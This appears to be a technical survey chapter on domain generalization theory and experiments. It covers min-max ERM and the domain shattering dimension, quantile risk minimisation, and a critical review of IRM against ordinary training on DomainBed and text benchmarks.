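Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) proposed this model in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* to automate a laboratory task. Flow cytometry measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before looking for leukaemia, a pathologist must separate the lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) from the other cells, usually by drawing boundaries on scatter plots by hand. Each patient is a domain and each cell is an example. The measurements vary between patients, but laboratories have records of many earlier patients whose cells an expert has labelled. Blanchard and colleagues treat these patients and the new one as independent draws from a distribution over domains, and aim for a low average error on new patients.

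One term in the error bound shrinks as the number of cells per patient grows, but others shrink only with the number of patients N, as 1/√N, so more cells can't make up for too few patients.

The predictor also uses the new patient's unlabelled cells, so it isn't source-only. Using them made little difference in a test with 10 training patients and 25 test patients. The method misclassified 2.29% of test cells, compared with 2.32% for a single classifier trained on the pooled training cells.

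In *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study average risk when the learner has no data from the new domain. They note that the learner can keep just one example from each training domain. These examples are independent draws from the mixture of all domains, so ordinary learning theory applies, with the number of domains in place of the number of examples. Ignoring constants, the ERM formula implies that a class of VC dimension 10 needs thousands of domains to come within 0.05 of the lowest average risk.

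Garg and colleagues find this argument unsatisfying because it makes no use of further examples from the same domain. They show that knowing which examples come from the same domain can help in other ways. For instance, they trained a classifier to sort university web pages into categories such as "student" and "course". Removing features that were highly predictive at one university but not at another improved its predictions for further universities.

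A classifier with a low average risk can still fail completely on some domains. An average risk of 0.25 could mean that it makes no errors at three quarters of hospitals and misdiagnoses every patient at the rest. By Markov's inequality, the risk can exceed 0.3 on up to 83% of domains when the average is 0.25, but on at most 3.3% when the average is 0.01. The problem is therefore serious mainly when a very low average risk can't be achieved.

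### One classifier that is acceptable everywhere

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) look for a classifier that does reasonably well on nearly every domain. A classifier *fails* on a domain if its risk there exceeds τ, the highest acceptable risk (0.3, for example). Its *failure share* is the probability that it fails on a domain drawn at random from the population.

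The only assumption about how the domains relate to each other is that some hypothesis h* in H has an acceptable risk on all of them. It needn't be the best hypothesis on any single domain. The theorem also requires the risk of h* to be below τ by some margin.

ERM is unsuitable for this goal. In an example from the paper, H contains two classifiers. One has a risk of 0.3 on every domain, while the other has a risk of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the rest. Their average risks are 0.3 and 0.25, so ERM on pooled data picks the second, which does no better than random guessing on half of all new domains. That is the right choice if the goal is the lowest average risk, but not if the goal is an acceptable risk on every domain.

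*Min-max ERM* uses the domain labels. It estimates the risk of every hypothesis on every training domain, then returns the hypothesis whose highest estimated risk is lowest. In the example, it picks the first classifier unless all n training domains come from the half on which the second makes no errors. This happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 3% for five domains. If the second classifier failed on only 10% of domains, the learner would need 29 training domains for a 95% chance of seeing one where it fails.

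The risk estimates must all be accurate to within some ε. By standard results, this takes on the order of (VC dimension + log(n/δ))/ε² examples per domain. With VC dimension 10, n = 94, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,000 patients per hospital, ignoring constants.

### The domain shattering dimension

The number of domains needed depends on both the hypothesis class H and the family of possible domains. A rich class causes no difficulty if all domains are alike, and varied domains cause none if every hypothesis has acceptable risk on them. Dwork and colleagues define a dimension that captures this interaction.

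Fix the threshold τ and a margin α > 0. The class H *shatters* a set of domains if, for every subset E of the set, some hypothesis in H has

- risk below τ − α on every domain in E
- risk above τ on every other domain in the set.

The *domain shattering dimension*, written s here, is the size of the largest set of domains that H shatters. It resembles the VC dimension, with domains in place of inputs and "acceptable" or "fails" in place of labels.

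For example, take τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, and suppose there are three hospitals and four classifiers with these risks:

| Classifier | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| h2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| h3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| h4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The class shatters hospitals 1 and 2, because h1 has risk below 0.2 at both, h2 only at hospital 1, h3 only at hospital 2, and h4 at neither. It doesn't shatter hospitals 2 and 3, because every classifier that fails at one also fails at the other. Shattering all three hospitals would take at least eight classifiers, so s = 2. If we raise τ to 0.5, no classifier fails anywhere and s = 0.

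The fixed threshold distinguishes this dimension from the older *fat-shattering dimension*, which allows a different threshold for each domain. The fat-shattering dimension can be large even when every hypothesis has an acceptable risk on every domain and the learner therefore needs no training domains.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose h* has a risk of at most τ − α − 2ε on every domain, and the learner draws n training domains. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the failure share of the classifier that min-max ERM returns is at most of order

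(s · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

For s = 2 and δ = 0.05, with the constant set to 1, the bound is 45% for 100 domains and about 10% for 1,000. The algorithm doesn't use τ or α, so the bound applies at any threshold far enough above the risk of h*. Raising the threshold and increasing the margin correspondingly never increases s.

The first step of the proof is that min-max ERM returns a classifier whose true risk is below τ − α on every training domain, because the classifier's worst estimated risk is no higher than that of h* and each estimate is off by less than ε.

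We next show that classifiers with this property rarely fail on new domains. For a finite class, the earlier calculation with 94 patients also applies to hospitals. If H contains 1,000 classifiers, 94 training domains are enough to rule out, with at least 95% probability, every classifier with a failure share above 10%.

For an infinite class, the proof turns each hypothesis h into a *partial concept*, a function on domains that may be undefined in places. Its value on a domain is

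- 1 if the risk of h is above τ
- 0 if the risk of h is below τ − α
- undefined if the risk lies in between.

This class of functions has VC dimension s by definition. The returned classifier's function is 0 on all n training domains, and the proof must bound how often it is 1 across the population of domains.

We draw a second batch of n domains. For large enough n, a function that equals 1 on more than a fraction γ of the population also equals 1 on more than γn/2 domains in the second batch, with probability at least 1/2. We then pool the two batches and split the 2n domains at random into two new batches of n. If the function equals 1 on more than γn/2 of the pooled domains, the probability that none of those domains lands in the first new batch is at most (1 − γ/4)ⁿ.

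The last step is to multiply this probability by the number of different patterns the functions can produce on 2n domains. If every value were defined, this number would be at most about (2n)^s. When some values are undefined, a theorem by Alon and others shows that the gaps can be filled so that about (2n)^(s · log 2n) patterns are enough, up to a constant in the exponent. The logarithm of this number is of order s · log² n, which gives the bound.

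The result covers every hypothesis with a risk below τ − α on all training domains, so it doesn't matter which such hypothesis the learner picks. In Case C, by contrast, two rules made no errors on the source, but one of them misclassified every target patient. If hospitals like that target made up a substantial share of the population, the training domains would probably include some, and the bad rule would be excluded because of its errors there.

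The domain shattering dimension is generally hard to compute, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. However, a learner with enough domains can test a classifier without knowing it, because under the population assumption held-out source domains can stand in for the target. If the classifier's risk is acceptable at all 59 randomly drawn hospitals that supplied no training data, we can say with 95% confidence that its risk is unacceptable at fewer than 5% of hospitals in the population.

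### A nearly matching lower bound

The dependence on s is unavoidable in general. Dwork and colleagues prove that with n training domains, no algorithm can guarantee a failure share below the order of (s + log(1/δ))/n, which matches the upper bound up to a factor of log² n. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang) also proves a hardness result for the number of training domains.

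The lower bound doesn't hold for every family of domains. If the domains have disjoint supports, a single classifier can be optimal on all of them by using a separate rule on each support. A learner that knows the family can return this classifier without seeing any training domain, even if s is large.

The proof therefore adds to the family a domain D₀, on which no hypothesis in H makes any errors, and a "twin" for each of s domains that H shatters. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the twin of a domain D consists of 71% examples from D₀ and 29% examples from D with the labels flipped. Any classifier then has a risk of at least 22.2% on at least one of D and its twin. These additions don't change s.

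Suppose a population consists mostly of D₀ and contains one member of each of the s pairs, each with a small probability. Because H shatters the original domains, some hypothesis has a risk below 20% on every domain in this population. But if neither member of a pair appears in the training data, the learner can't tell which one the population contains, so the two-target argument applies to that pair.

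The bounds leave a gap, because this lower bound applies to thresholds below 22.2%, while the upper bound guarantees a risk of at most 30%. Dwork and colleagues also leave open whether fewer domains would suffice if the learner could adapt its classifier to unlabelled data from the new domain, as in the flow cytometry problem.

### Simple classes and similar domains

If H has VC dimension d, then s is at most of order d · log(1/α). Therefore, every class learnable from a finite sample in a single domain also needs only finitely many domains.

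Suppose H shatters k domains. It then contains 2^k hypotheses, any two of which differ in risk by more than α on at least one domain. A sample of order k/α² examples from each domain is enough to preserve these differences, so the 2^k hypotheses label the combined sample, which has order k²/α² examples, in 2^k different ways. A class of VC dimension d can label m examples in at most about (m/d)^d ways, so k is at most of order d · log(1/α).

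The logarithm is necessary, since even threshold rules, which have VC dimension 1, can shatter several domains. If the correct labels alternate along the line, a threshold rule's risk goes up and down as the threshold moves. Dwork and colleagues choose a different pattern of labels for each of k domains, so that 2^k thresholds produce all 2^k combinations of acceptable risk and failure. The differences in risk roughly halve with each additional domain. For τ = 0.3 and α = 0.01, the construction shatters four domains.

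The dimension can also be much smaller than d if the domains are similar. Let the distance between two domains be the largest difference between a hypothesis's risks on them, taken over hypotheses whose risk is at most τ on at least one of the two. This discrepancy measure excludes hypotheses that do badly on both domains. If every domain in the family is within α/2 of one of m representative domains, then s is at most m.

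Two domains near the same representative can't both belong to a shattered set, because a hypothesis with risk below τ − α on one of them has risk below τ − α/2 on the representative, and so below τ on the other. So if hospitals come in five types and differ little within each type, s is at most 5, however complex H is.

One training domain is enough if all domains are within α of each other. For example, suppose that covariate shift holds and no region of inputs is more than 1.1 times as common in one domain as in another. A risk of 0.3 in one domain can then be at most 0.33 in any other.

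### Between the average and the worst case

Min-max ERM can fail if a few domains are unusual. Suppose that half of all patients are ill and that 1% of hospitals record their diagnoses reversed. With 100 training hospitals, the probability of including at least one of these is 63%. A classifier with a risk of 5% at the other hospitals has a risk of 95% there. Min-max ERM would therefore select a classifier that labels every patient healthy, which has a risk of 50% everywhere. The assumption that one hypothesis is acceptable on every domain excludes this case.

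Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) propose a compromise called *quantile risk minimisation* in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. It selects the predictor with the lowest q-quantile of risk, for a chosen q between 0 and 1. The q-quantile is the smallest t such that the predictor's risk is at most t on at least a share q of domains. At q = 1, this is the worst-case risk, ignoring domains with probability zero. At q = 0.5, it is the median risk, which equals the average if the risks are spread symmetrically. In the example of the wrongly recorded diagnoses, setting q = 0.95 selects the classifier with a risk of 5%.

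Dwork and colleagues fix the acceptable risk and bound the share of domains that exceed it. Quantile risk minimisation instead fixes that share and minimises the risk level the other domains must stay within, without requiring a hypothesis that is acceptable on every domain.

The learner has to estimate the quantile from its training domains. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the training risks, which gives some probability to risks higher than any observed in training. They prove that the estimated q-quantile approaches the true one, uniformly over all predictors, as both the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow. With few domains, q still controls how cautious the method is, but it is no longer an accurate probability.

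If the curve is a normal distribution, the method minimises

mean risk + z_q · (standard deviation of the risks across domains),

where z_q is 0 at q = 0.5, about 1.64 at q = 0.95 and about 2.33 at q = 0.99. Take the two classifiers from the ERM example. The first has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0, and the second has 0.25 for both. The method prefers the first once z_q exceeds 0.2, which happens at about q = 0.58. The exact quantiles would switch at q = 0.5, so the normal approximation is slightly off.

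As q approaches 1, z_q grows without limit, and so does the penalty on any difference in risk between domains. If the class contains any predictor with equal risk on all training domains, the method converges to one with the lowest risk among them. This connects quantile risk minimisation to the search for invariant predictors, but equal risk is a different requirement from IRM's, which is that the same classifier be optimal in every domain.

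Two versions of the regression example show the difference. In both, X1 is a cause of the label and X2 an effect.

- **Only the noise in X2 varies.** Eastwood and colleagues use this version, with a label noise of variance 2. Predictors that use X2 have a different loss in each domain. Among those that ignore it, X1 has the lowest loss, which is always 2. In their simulation with 1,000 domains, the predictor approached X1 as q approached 1.
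- **The label noise σ² varies.** This is the version of Arjovsky and colleagues. The loss of X1 is σ², so it differs between domains, while the loss of X2 is always 1. X2 is the only linear predictor with equal losses, so the method converges to X2 as q approaches 1, whereas IRM selects X1.

The theorem on recovering the causal predictor therefore assumes that this predictor has the same risk in every domain, and that the domains vary enough that no other linear predictor has a risk that is both equal across them and as low. In the second version, X2 is a good choice if σ² is the only thing that varies in the population and is usually large, but a bad one if X2 can change independently of the label.

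Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on photographs of wild animals, in which each camera is a domain. They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48. The table shows the average loss per camera and three quantiles.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Quantile, q = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
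| Quantile, q = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, q = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training with q = 0.9 gave the lowest 90% quantile, and q = 0.99 gave the lowest loss on the worst camera, as intended. But each figure in the last column depends on a single camera. Training with q = 0.9 also gave a lower median than training with q = 0.5, which the theory doesn't predict. All three quantile settings had a lower mean loss than ERM, which is also surprising because ERM targets the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the means may be lower because 48 test cameras are too few, or because the test cameras don't come from the same population as the training cameras.

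### Which new domains the guarantee covers

To meet the population assumption, Eastwood and colleagues suggest drawing 100 US hospitals at random, labelling data from each, training with the desired q, and deploying the classifier at all US hospitals. Its risk should be no higher than estimated at about a fraction q of them. They concede that domains are rarely independent draws in practice, since hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. If the training hospitals are volunteers, the guarantee applies at best to hospitals that would volunteer.

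Good results on a target outside the population need another explanation. In the coloured-digits experiment, the two training domains give no reason to expect a test domain in which the colour usually disagrees with the label. Quantile risk minimisation still reached 71.4% accuracy there when training started from an ERM-trained network, and 53.4% from a random start, compared with 27.9% for ERM. It succeeded because a classifier that uses only the digit has the same risk in every domain, so a strong preference for equal risks leads the network to ignore colour.

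Even with random sampling, the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular target. Suppose that 5% of hospitals are rural clinics, and that a classifier fails at all of them and nowhere else. A guarantee that it fails at no more than 5% of hospitals still holds, even though it fails at every rural clinic. A guarantee for rural clinics would require training on a random sample of them. The clinics could pool their records, even if each has too few to train its own classifier.

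## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training in experiments?

On standard image benchmarks, IRM and similar methods have not beaten ERM. They do much better in tests where researchers plant a misleading feature, vary its strength between the training domains and reverse it in the target. To compare these results, we need to know which theoretical conditions each test met, and whether researchers could have chosen each method's settings without target data.

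### DomainBed

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, a software testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. The version they published in 2021 covers 14 algorithms and seven image datasets. Two contain modified handwritten digits: the coloured digits, and a set in which the digits are rotated by a different angle in each domain. The other five contain real images. In PACS, for example, the four domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

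For each dataset, they hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried each algorithm with 20 random settings per hidden domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. On the real images, every algorithm started from a standard image network, ResNet-50, pretrained on the ImageNet collection.

They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

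- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. This assumes that the target resembles those domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out domains. This assumes that the training domains and the target come from one population of domains.
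- **Test-domain validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on examples from the target. This is oracle selection, so the result is not source-only.

The table shows the average accuracy over all seven datasets, and the accuracy on the coloured digits alone.

| Selection rule | ERM, all | IRM, all | CORAL, all | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
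| Training-domain | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their table, at 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation, but they report that no improvement was statistically significant. Replacing a smaller network with ResNet-50 improved ERM by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm improved on ERM.

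Under training-domain validation, IRM is 8.5 points behind ERM summed over all seven datasets, and 7.0 of those points come from DomainNet. IRM with a penalty weight of zero is the same as ERM, so this gap may only mean that 20 random hyperparameter settings were too few to find a good one.

The theory gives little reason to expect IRM to beat ERM on the real images. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the domain changes the images in these datasets but probably carries no information about the correct label. For example, a dog is labelled "dog" in both a photograph and a drawing. This is close to covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues showed that IRM has no advantage over ERM if every domain covers the same inputs. Photographs and sketches don't cover the same inputs, so support overlap may also fail. PACS has only four domains, and the learner trains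 on three of them. In the linear Gaussian model, three domains are enough to rule out at most two spurious dimensions, while a ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features.

### Choosing settings without target data

On the coloured digits, IRM beats ERM by ten points if researchers use target data to choose the settings. If they use validation data from the training domains instead, the two methods perform about equally.

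These figures are averages over three tests, each with a different domain as the target. In the original test, the target is the reversed domain, where colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images. In the other two tests, the reversed domain is one of the training domains. Colour then agrees with the label in about half of the pooled training images, so the digit predicts the label better. A classifier that used only colour in the original test and only the digit in the other two would average (10 + 75 + 75)/3 = 53%. Both methods scored close to this, which suggests that neither avoided relying on colour in the one test where it was misleading.

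In that test, colour alone predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images and the digit alone for 75%, so validation on source data will select settings with a weak penalty. Leave-one-domain-out validation has the further problem that holding out one of the two training domains leaves only one, and the IRM constraint then excludes nothing.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings requires assumptions about the target, just as training does, and that an algorithm without a selection rule is therefore incomplete. The two-target argument supports their claim because it also applies to choosing settings. Choosing settings is even harder for the coloured digits, because the wrong settings score better on the source data.

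### Weight averaging

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* reports more recent results on the five real-image datasets, including results for SWAD, which averages the network's weights from different points in training. It also introduces subspace representation alignment (SRA), which groups inputs by their predicted label probabilities and makes the features within each group similar across domains. Matching within groups is meant to avoid the errors that unequal class proportions cause.

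| Method | Average accuracy alone | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| IRM | 61.6% | 65.4% |
| IRM + bottleneck | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| SRA | 64.6% | 67.9% |

Weight averaging raised ERM's accuracy by 3.6 points, but adding IRM to weight averaging lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Combining the predictions of several networks trained with both SRA and SWAD raised average accuracy to 68.6%.

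The text claims that SRA beats all the other methods on every dataset, but according to the table this is true only with SWAD. Without it, SRA reaches 76.4% on the VLCS dataset, where IRM reaches 78.5%. (The table also gives ERM 73.5% on VLCS. This is probably a misprint for DomainBed's 77.5%, the only one of the two figures that fits the stated average.)

The paper's explanation is that averaging and ensembles retain more information about the invariant features. These accuracies don't test that explanation, because averaging might improve the classifier in every domain, as a larger network does.

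In a separate and more direct test of the information bottleneck, raising its weight from 1 to 100 lowered average accuracy on PACS from 88.1% to 75.8%. Most of the loss came from sketches, where accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed. This is probably because colour and texture help separate the classes in the other three domains, so a strong bottleneck can keep them and discard shape, which is nearly all a sketch contains. Ahuja and colleagues' theorem on the bottleneck excludes this case by assuming that spurious features are noisy versions of the invariant ones.

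### Does a larger shift between training domains help ERM?

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) offer a different explanation for ERM's good results. They argue that ERM approaches the invariant predictor when the training domains differ enough from each other.

They begin with a regression problem where X1 causes the label and the label causes X2. If the label noise has variance b and the noise in X2 has variance c, ERM gives X2 a weight of b/(b + c), which approaches zero as c grows. This requires a large c but no difference between domains, since a single domain with b = 1 and c = 99 gives a weight of 0.01. If b varies between domains instead, a larger shift makes ERM worse. In the earlier regression example, c was 1 and b was 1 in one training domain and 4 in the other, so ERM gave X2 a weight of 0.71. Changing the 4 to 100 raises the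 weight to 0.98.

Their general theorem concerns E domains with noise-free labels, where the Kullback-Leibler divergence between any two domains is at most α. It states that, for any estimator, the share of domains whose labelling function differs from the estimator by at least some ε is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1) + √(log(1/δ)/(2E)).

A larger α makes this bound smaller, which Zheng and Teng interpret as a benefit of shift. However, the proof is wrong because it uses a lower bound from Fano's lemma as an upper bound. The lemma, a standard result about guessing which of several distributions produced the data, shows that the average error is *at least* 1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1).

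A simple example contradicts the theorem. Suppose there are 201 domains with slightly different inputs, every input has label 1, and an estimator always predicts 0. With α = log 100 and δ = 0.05, the theorem implies that the estimator is wrong in at most 9% of the domains, but it is wrong in all of them. The proof of the paper's second theorem, which covers noisy labels, has the same error.

Zheng and Teng also ran experiments on coloured digits. Colour disagreed with the label in 10% of images in the first training domain, either 20% or 50% in the second, and 90% in the target. They used default settings and about 3,000 images per training domain. The table shows accuracy on the target.

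| Method | Training domains 10% and 20% | Training domains 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRMv1 | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| IRMv1 with a trainable scale instead of w = 1 | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

ERM did improve, but not because of the larger shift. ERM pools its training data, and the pooled distribution depends only on the average rate at which colour disagrees with the label, which is 15% in the first column and 30% in the second. Two identical domains with a rate of 30% each would give ERM the same pooled distribution as domains with 10% and 50%. The average matters because the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the first column and worse in the second.

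IRM needs the domains to differ. Measuring the effect of that difference requires widening it while keeping the average across domains fixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* did this for text and found that IRM's target accuracy tended to rise as the difference widened.

### When the source of the data predicts the label

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study what they call provenance shift, in which the relation between the label and the source of the data changes. For example, one hospital may at first contribute clinical notes selected as likely to mention drug abuse, and later ordinary notes. A classifier that relies on this hospital's abbreviations will then predict drug abuse too often.

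Tan and colleagues compared 18 methods on three text datasets. They tried 16 random settings for each method and ran the best one five times. In their main tests, about 20% of the training examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and these percentages were swapped in the target. The learner saw both sources in training, so neither was a new domain, but the reversal is the kind of change IRM is meant to handle. The table shows the lowest accuracy on any group of target examples.

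| Method | Drug abuse | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The standard deviations for these methods on single datasets were 2 to 6 points, so IRM's advantage over ERM may be due to chance. Downsampling discards training examples until the source no longer predicts the label, and upsampling does the same by repeating examples. Both then run ERM. Like IRM, and unlike plain ERM, they use information about which source each example came from.

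However, this test violates IRM's main condition. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of positive notes and 10% of negative ones at both hospitals. A note containing it has a 97% chance of being positive at the hospital where 80% of notes are positive, but only a 69% chance at the other. IRM would treat the phrase as spurious, even though the classifier should use it.

Tan and colleagues instead derive the condition that predictions should be independent of the source among examples with the same label. The phrase satisfies this condition. But using an unsuitable condition can't fully explain the weak results of invariance methods, because CDANN, which tries to match features across sources within each class, averaged only 56%.

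### Planted shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* kept the classes balanced in every domain, and IRM did much better. Its nine main tests combine three text datasets with three ways a shortcut can arise: the label produces it, a hidden factor influences both the shortcut and the label, or the selection of examples links the two. In the first kind of test, the researchers inserted words that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training domain, 90% in the other and none in the target. ERM and IRM both trained a linear classifier on fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language model.

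IRM was more accurate than ERM on the target in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gap came from telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions when the inserted words were misleading. ERM was right 14.7% of the time and IRM 72.8%. On the source, IRM was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, so choosing between the two methods by source accuracy would have selected ERM every time.

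These tests suit IRM well. Each contains one shortcut whose strength differs between the training domains, so two domains can be enough to expose it. In the tests with inserted words, the researchers also flipped 20% of the labels, so the rest of the text doesn't fully determine the label. This avoids IRM's failure with fully informative features.

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In the first, the classifier identified a person's profession from a biography. The person's gender was typical of the profession in 99% of cases in one training domain, 80% in the other and none in the target. Over ten pairs of professions, ERM averaged 43% accuracy and IRM 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRM reached only 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

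The second experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews as a cue to whether the review was positive. Under ERM, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, and overall accuracy on the target reviews was 73.9%. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM reduced this drop to 14.6 points and raised overall accuracy to 74.5%. With a weight of 100, the drop was 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. The best setting thus depends on how often names will be misleading in the target, which the source data don't show.

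The researchers constructed the domains in both experiments, by resampling the biographies in one and inserting names into the reviews in the other. Groups that already exist in the data have been less useful as domains. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Dranker and colleagues (2021) found that IRM had limited benefits when they used genres of text as domains, and worked better when they built domains to differ in a known bias.

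There is less evidence about models that generate text. Cheng (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, writes that IRM and related methods were designed mainly for classification, and that nobody had adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights.

A good result on one shifted test may also be weak evidence about performance on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models' results on different shifted test sets after controlling for accuracy on ordinary data. The remaining correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a somewhat more encouraging result from fine-tuning two vision-language models, without an invariance penalty,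 on examples with many kinds of spurious correlation. As the share of such examples grew, accuracy rose on kinds of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data but fell on ordinary examples.

### Can the benchmarks detect spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the popular benchmarks can't show whether a classifier relies on spurious features. If a feature helps on the source but hurts on the target, classifiers that rely on it more should do better on the source and worse on the target. On the coloured digits, a classifier that uses only colour has 85% accuracy on the source and 10% on the target, while one that uses only the digit has 75% on both.

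On most benchmarks, by contrast, classifiers with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reliably reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the two accuracies shouldn't be strongly positively correlated when those conditions hold. If they are right, ERM's success on these benchmarks is not evidence against methods that remove spurious features.

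*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism, based on how earlier benchmarks were built. One benchmark of satellite images tests on pictures taken several years after the training pictures, but does not reverse a correlation found in training. Waterbirds, a set of bird images, contains a spurious correlation but no unseen domain. The coloured digits have both, but *Spawrious* describes them as too simple to represent real images.

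Averages can also hide harmful correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard target sets for groups of similar examples on which higher source accuracy goes with *lower* target accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the target set. So these benchmarks may contain the relevant shift after all, even though the average accuracy doesn't show it.

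Benchmarks designed around spurious correlations have problems too. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one of these benchmarks often do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. This is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of the target domain.

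### Pretraining on the target domain

Source-only training also assumes that the training data contains nothing from the target domain, but web data used for pretraining may contain a lot from it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) studies this problem in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP recognises objects well in drawings and other renditions. Earlier work had shown that it still did so when trained without images that were too similar to the test images, but many other renditions remained in the training data.

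The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions and used it to extract 57 million natural images from a large web collection. A CLIP model trained only on these did much worse on renditions than the original model. They conclude that the original model did well because it had seen renditions in training, not because it could generalise to a new domain.

DomainBed may have a milder form of this problem, because its networks are pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. On PACS, ERM's accuracy was 97.2% when the target was photographs and between 79.3% and 84.7% for the other three domains. Photographs may be easier to classify, but the pretrained network has also seen many of them. That exposure makes the benchmark a poor test of source-only guarantees, though it is no drawback for someone who wants to classify photographs.

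### Two readings of the record

Invariance methods may add little. They have not clearly beaten ERM on DomainBed, and when Tan and colleagues reversed a correlation, simple resampling helped far more than IRM. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains over ERM only when the spurious correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance on the target. Even then, domain generalisation methods did much worse than a classifier trained on data without the spurious feature. Part of the problem may be the IRMv1 penalty rather than the principle of invariance, since *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance.

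The other interpretation is that the benchmarks seldom contain the shift these methods were designed for. The positive correlation between source and target accuracy supports this, as do IRM's large gains on text with planted shortcuts.

IRMv1 can make a classifier rely much less on a planted shortcut if the shortcut's strength varies between training domains, the classes are balanced and the penalty weight is suitable. None of these experiments shows that it can do the same for a naturally occurring shortcut when the domains were not constructed for the purpose and the settings are chosen using only source data.

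An experiment that could separate the two readings would need a natural dataset on which ERM classifiers with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. The groups that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found are a possible starting point. The experiment would also need

- training domains in which the strength of the shortcut varies
- evidence that a better classifier is possible, such as the greyscale model for the coloured digits
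- pretraining data that exclude the target domain
- a rule for choosing the penalty weight that the researchers fix before looking at any target data
- a comparison with resampling as well as with ERM.

If IRM outperformed ordinary training in several such comparisons, its poor results on DomainBed would mostly reflect the choice of datasets. If it did worse, that explanation would no longer hold.

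It would also help to know what kinds of errors remain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) divides them into four types. The classifier may fit even the training domains badly. The feature map may fail to separate the classes in the target. It may separate them, but no single classifier works for both source and target. Or such a classifier may exist, but training picks a different one. Invariance penalties mainly address the last two types, so a benchmark on which most errors are of the first two can't show much about whether the penalties work.
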